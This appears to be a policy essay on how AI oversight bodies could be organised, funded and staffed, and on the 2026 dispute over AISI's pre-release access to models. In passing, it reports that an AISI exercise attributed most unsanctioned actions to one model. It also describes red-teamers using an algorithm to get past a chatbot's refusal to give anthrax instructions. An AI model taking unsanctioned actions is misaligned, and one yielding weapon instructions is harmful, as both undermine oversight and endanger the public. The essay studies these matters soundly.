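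The third premise is true of most countries but less so of the EU, which has a law, an enforcement office and a market that developers want. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the EU and the United States could already control the leading companies by enforcing existing European AI law and hacking laws. He favours prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His view of existing law is too optimistic, because it is hard to apply the EU AI Act to a test in California or a hacking statute to software. But legislators could remove those obstacles by rewording the statutes, without creating a new institution.

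The dispute is mostly about the fourth premise, and whether it holds depends on what the body would do. In the Medicare case, a scientific panel could have explained the breach afterwards. Joint testing would probably have missed it, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. An audit could have warned before June that the United States had no reporting rule, though Congress could have ignored the warning. An inspector with a right to see logs might have found the breach, but only by choosing to search billions of runs. A shared duty to report incidents, which requires little more than a secure mailbox and a deadline, would have helped Australia more directly than any of these.

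The American objection, based on sovereignty, is that elected governments should not hand decisions about a vital technology to officials they cannot remove. This applies to a body that could ban a model, but it is a much weaker objection to audits. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, publish their findings, and each state decides how to respond. The United States has also accepted international inspectors in its chemical plants because other countries had to accept them too.

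Spielkamp warns that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. Governments can move quickly without a treaty, as they did with the Financial Action Task Force, but its standards are not legally binding, so it relies on other countries and banks to enforce them.

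Foreign inspectors might copy a model's weights or learn to use it for hacking. In 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that samples from American plants not be sent to laboratories abroad. AI inspectors could work under similar limits, running their tests on the developer's premises and taking home only the scores. That would protect the weights, although the inspectors would still learn something about the company's methods. A body that audits regulators or collects incident reports would hardly face this problem.

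A mistake by a single world licensing office would affect every country, and the office could give way to pressure from the largest governments and companies. In aviation, other regulators had largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the second crash China grounded it two days before the United States did. If only one authority in the world had been entitled to decide, passengers would have waited longer for the grounding. This is a strong argument against giving an international body the exclusive right to license AI. It also supports having more than one reviewer test the same model.

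**Hold-out states.** If the United States or China stays outside an international review body, developers there escape review, and members may fear that they are slowing down only themselves. The shipping rule partly addresses this for products, because members can apply the same standards to outsiders' models at the point of sale. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. But those countries needed to buy the chemicals or products made with them. In AI, the likely hold-outs are the sellers, and members that shut out both American and Chinese models would have few good substitutes. Internal use and testing involve no sale, so the rule does not cover them. Any solution would need at least one of the two governments to take part.

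The objections therefore apply most strongly to a global licensing body and least to audits and shared incident reports, which need no access to models and could start with the countries willing to take part. Audits would also be the easiest to ignore.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries will never host a frontier developer, but their citizens use the models and their computers are exposed to AI agents. The UN panel gives these countries a fair share of seats. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries. One of its two chairs must come from a developing country, a post now held by Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. The Global Dialogue is open to all governments, but it meets for at most two days a year.

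A body with real powers would need a voting rule that both powerful and weaker countries could accept. The IAEA's outgoing board fills 13 of the next board's 35 seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol is governed by seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group. With a similar rule for AI, the United States and China could not impose a standard on other countries or have one imposed on them.

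Governments need technical expertise to use their votes in international bodies well. Small countries can pool their experts, as six independent states in the eastern Caribbean do by sharing a single aviation authority. They can also test things that the large institutes cannot. The UN panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that an evaluator who doesn't know the language would be unlikely to notice. Kenya's membership of the institutes' network and the inclusion of Kiswahili in the second joint exercise show how such knowledge can enter international testing.

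Some of these countries have leverage despite their lack of AI developers. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that such countries matter if they host the data centres that train advanced models, supply the workers whose ratings help refine them, or have engineers who can modify open models into more dangerous ones. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre, signed the September call. It could make inspection a condition of using the data centre, though it would risk losing the investment to a country with looser requirements.

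Abungu and colleagues also point to the influence of developing countries on earlier treaties. In 2001 these countries persuaded the World Trade Organization to declare that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. The same countries have resisted climate rules that they feared would hold back their economies. If they come to see advanced AI as essential to their development, they may use their votes to demand faster access to it, and oppose strict testing as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves. The September signatories seem to have anticipated this, since they call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

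## Money, staff and access for local reviewers

A government that signs a call for stronger oversight still needs people who can test models, money to pay them and access to the models, and a statute doesn't guarantee any of these. In 2026 the reviewer with the best testers had no power to give developers orders, and the reviewer with the strongest legal powers had to negotiate for access to a model.

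### Power and capacity

| | Has the means to test | Lacks the means, or depends on the developer for access |
|---|---|---|
| **Can compel a developer** | China's internet regulator, for what chatbots say; the FDA, for medicines | The EU's AI Office; California |
| **Cannot compel a developer** | AISI; CAISI, on a smaller scale | Most other governments |

The AI Office's experience shows that a law may achieve little if the regulator cannot get access to the models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission had not yet decided which department would receive OpenAI's model or how to keep it secure. Since August the Office has been able to demand access, although an American export order can still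 prevent it.

CAISI has expertise, but neither companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on its advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market, and that the results had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision among themselves.

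AISI has no such power either, but it is closer to the people who have it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, but the public can check only what the companies publish.

### What the reviewers have to spend

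The AI Security Institute (AISI) received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, but *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* does not specify over how many years. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

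Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Transformer puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. As a result, Transformer calculates that AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, while AP puts it at about eight times. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

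The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request for NIST would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. In June, two NIST officials put the total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). With the extra money, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, but Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its evaluations.

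The budget request with money for CAISI would also cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress add. Biotechnology would lose $20 million, although one of CAISI's jobs is to find out whether models help people make biological weapons.

Pay is also a problem, since most of the new scientists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000, far less than a frontier developer offers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the government should recruit experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. These recruits would have current knowledge, but they would know they were returning to the industry they were testing.

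The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as engineers. The Commission moved about €46.5 million from existing programmes to set up the Office. It also offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside specialists to help assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contracting specialists is faster than hiring them, but the Office has to be able to judge their work.

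The 27 member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but most of them missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities. In spring 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points still covered fewer than half of them. Staffing an authority is also much harder than naming one. Ireland named 15 in September 2025, nearly all of them existing regulators with other work to do. Spain created a dedicated agency, which started with a budget of €5 million and a plan for about 40 staff. The Act requires each country to report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities have enough money and staff, but it does not require anyone to publish the reports, so no reliable total exists for either. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the slower countries time to catch up.

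Official figures for poorer countries are scarce, and the clearest comes from India. In March 2024 its government approved a national AI programme worth 103.7 billion rupees over five years. About 205 million rupees of that (0.2%, or roughly $2.5 million) was for "safe and trusted AI". AISI spends that much in less than two weeks. In countries with no such budget line, a data protection office or a medicines regulator has to oversee AI. The World Health Organization has estimated that only about 30% of national medicines regulators work as they should.

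### Research ethics committees

In a medical trial of AI, the only local reviewer may be an ethics committee, whose members usually fit the work around other jobs. A survey for the World Health Organization in 2005 found that 10 of the 28 African countries that replied had no national committee. Many have set one up since, often with foreign help, but a committee that can judge the dose of a drug may have nobody who can judge software. Unlike a tablet, a model can also change during a trial, because the developer can update it on its own servers, and the committee will find out only if the researchers tell it.

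The United States rarely inspects its own review committees either. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the office overseeing about 2,300 of these committees made three or four routine inspections a year in total.

Some American research ethics committees are companies that charge researchers for each review. In 2009 GAO investigators invented a surgical gel and a doctor to test it, and sent the plan to three of these companies. Two rejected it. The third, Coast IRB, approved it, and closed soon after the investigators revealed the deception. Three companies are too few to show how common the problem is. The two rejections suggest that paid reviewers can be honest, but Coast's approval shows why someone has to check their work.

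### How AISI lost access and regained it

AISI's funding did not protect its access to models from a decision in Washington. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release access.

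On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners. It was the first time Anthropic had released a model without AISI testing it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

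On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York the same day. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

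A senior American official said this was because the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and because the companies were American. The official called the approach "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the government either applied the policy loosely or had already finished with GPT-6 Astra when AISI tested it in August.

The first reason is serious, because a model that finds flaws in software could find them in American power stations, and a government may reasonably want a few weeks to repair them before anyone else looks. But AISI belongs to a close ally and had handled such models for years. The delay also had a drawback for the United States, because AISI had found weaknesses in earlier models that the companies thought worth listing.

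On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which could not get a comment from the White House or either company. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change of attitude.

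On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models but named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the statement does not establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan told reporters, in remarks quoted by The Indian Express, that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

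The interruption lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and did no known harm. It matters more for countries that rely on Britain. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, announced on 1 December that Burnham was opening AISI's expertise to other countries. If Ghana, for example, accepted the offer, it would depend on AISI, whose access depends on the developers' consent, which depends in turn on the White House. If that access ended again, Ghana would have no part in the discussions and might not learn that it had happened.

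It still makes sense for a small state to rely on another country's review, as in aviation, but the state should ask for the terms in writing. It needs to know which models the reviewer has tested, whether the version tested is the one on sale, and how soon it will hear if a developer withdraws.

### Who pays the reviewer

**Tax funding** keeps a reviewer independent of the companies it tests but dependent on politicians. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while AI models became much more capable. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, but Transformer reported that a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. Budgets can also arrive late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills on 12 November for a fiscal year that had begun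 on 1 October.

Political control can affect the findings as well as the funding. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the center to get more money and attention if it works near the president. Both could happen, but the move would be less worrying if the center still published its results.

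**Fees for each review** have the longest record in American drug regulation. Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA to review new drugs, and in fiscal 2026 an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's human drug programme. The law provides some protection against capture, because a company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But the FDA negotiates the fee programme's terms with the industry every five years, and it accepts deadlines for its decisions in return for the money.

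The deadlines brought the faster reviews that Abiri praises, but researchers have argued for years about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the corrected estimates were weaker. In 2005 the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in how many the companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

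The two findings can both be true, since paying for more reviewers may do no harm on average even if a rush at the deadline leads to some bad decisions. For AI, the deadline is therefore more worrying than the fee. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and a tester who finds something odd on day 28 would face the deadline pressure that worried Carpenter.

**Industry levies** charge every large company a share of the regulator's costs, even if it has nothing under review. The regulator does not earn more by attracting more applicants, so it has less reason to please them. Britain's financial regulator gets all its funding from such payments. The New York department that will keep the state's register of AI developers already charges the banks and insurers it supervises.

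The formula for a levy needs care. The EU charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit to fund its supervision of them. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the method for calculating the fees, but left them in place while the Commission corrected the mistake. A levy on profit would also collect nothing from an AI developer that runs at a loss, however dangerous its models are, so revenue or computing power would be a better basis.

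**Foreign aid** has paid for training and equipment for ethics committees and medicines regulators in Africa, partly through a research partnership between European and African governments. Aid suits these one-off costs but is a bad way to pay salaries, because a donor can stop for reasons unrelated to the recipient. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, in 2025, and many health programmes lost their money within weeks. Aid can also create a conflict of interest, because the donor may be funding the research that the committee has to judge.

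Countries can share scarce experts by pooling their reviewers. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together, and other countries in southern Africa have since joined. Assessors from different countries divide up the work on an application and write one report, and each government then makes its own decision. Countries lose little by sharing the technical work, because national values and laws matter at the decision stage. But a company with a favourable report may still wait for each country to act on it, so getting a decision from every country takes as long as the slowest one.

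### Capture without a fee

A company can influence a reviewer without paying it. AISI recruits from the companies it tests, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes an institute staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. In May the reporter watched four experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. Few people outside the industry know how to do this, so a rule against hiring from developers would protect AISI's independence but leave it without the expertise it needs.

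The evidence so far does not suggest that AISI goes easy on its staff's former employers. Its report on the July exercise attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model soon afterwards. The reported facts suggest that the White House was the cause, and nobody has shown that Anthropic was retaliating. But a reviewer that works by invitation can never quite rule out retaliation, and may soften its next report to keep its access.

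People can also leave government for the industry. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had assessed it. ARIA does not test or regulate models, so the case concerns research money and inside information more than AI oversight.

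Gifts from developers are harder to judge. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, about three times what AISI spends in a year. The credits cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to review developers. But a government that relies on two companies' products to run an important laboratory will find it harder to oppose them. It could reduce this risk by making sure the lab can switch suppliers.

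Private evaluators are in the weakest position. AP points out that developers can limit these firms' access and drop their evaluations. Under the White House Accord, developers will choose and hire their own auditors. The administration may go further and let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would have plenty of money and expertise, but its independence would depend on who appointed its board and whether a public agency could overrule it. The American aviation regulator could overrule Boeing, but it missed the fault in the 737 MAX because it had delegated so much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

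### Federal money as pressure on the states

American states that want to review AI face another financial problem, because the federal government can threaten to withhold money they receive for other purposes. In 2025 Senate Republicans proposed making federal broadband funds conditional on a freeze on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the plan.

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. The executive order of December 2025 that told the Justice Department to sue over "onerous" state AI laws also contained two financial threats:

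- The Commerce Department was to deny states with such laws part of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. The threat covered what remained after a state had paid for building its networks, which came to roughly $20 billion nationwide.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such a law, or promising not to enforce one while it received the money.

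Kratsios defended the order before a House committee in January, arguing that a patchwork of state laws favours the richest companies, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. That is a fair criticism of laws that apply to everyone, but a weak one of California's SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

The threats are legally doubtful. The constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. The Supreme Court accepted in 1987 that Congress could withhold 5% of a state's highway money to raise the drinking age, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, because a state could not realistically refuse. In 2025 federal judges blocked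 several attempts to make unrelated grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

The threat to withhold broadband money can influence states even while its legality is in dispute. California's share of the broadband programme was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of what the state spends from its general fund in a year. West Virginia's was about $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its yearly general revenue. Only part of either sum was at risk, but a legislator in West Virginia has far more reason to avoid a fight over an AI law. The pressure has not stopped the large states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois went ahead with its own law. The effect on poorer states is harder to measure, because there is no way to count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

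### What review would cost a small country

Suppose a country of five million people wants somebody to test each major model before its citizens use it. The assumptions are as follows:

- Six developers each release two major models a year, so there are 12 to test.
- A tester costs $200,000 a year. This is roughly the average salary in NIST's request for CAISI plus benefits.
- Every $1 spent on staff requires another $2 for computing, equipment and contractors, again close to the proportions in NIST's request.
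- A national team needs 20 testers. A team shared by six countries of the same size needs 30, because it has to deal with more languages and more governments, and each country also keeps two experts at home.
- A country that only reads other reviewers' reports needs three experts and no laboratory.

| | Tests alone | Shares a team with five others | Reads others' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the country per year | $12 million | $3.4 million | $0.6 million |
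| Cost per release | $1 million | about $280,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost per inhabitant | $2.40 | $0.68 | $0.12 |

Sharing cuts the country's bill by about 70%, and that estimate is probably low. NIST expects $16 million to produce four extra published evaluations in 2027, or $4 million each, although that money also pays for research and unpublished tests. The case for sharing gets stronger as tests become more expensive: at $4 million per model, the country would spend $48 million a year testing on its own and about $8.4 million if it shared the work.

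The country could try to recover its costs from developers. If all six countries tested alone and charged $1 million per release, a developer would pay $6 million for six versions of much the same test. A shared team could cover its own costs and those of the experts at home with a single fee of $1.7 million. If a developer made $1.5 million a year in profit from one of these countries and had two releases a year, it would owe that country $2 million in fees, so it would leave the market. The country's share of two pooled fees would be less than $600,000, so the developer would probably stay.

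Some of the work does not suit a shared team. Only someone in the country is likely to know whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in the local language, or whether an agent could break into the old software that runs its ports. The two national experts' time would be better spent on such questions than on repeating the hacking tests.

These sums do not include access to the models. A shared team acting for 30 million customers has more bargaining power than a country of five million, but a developer or its government could still refuse. The team would then cost $18 million a year and could test only models whose weights anyone can download. The six governments should therefore agree, before they hire anyone, not to let a company sell a model to their citizens until the team has had access to it, and they would have to be willing to go without the model.
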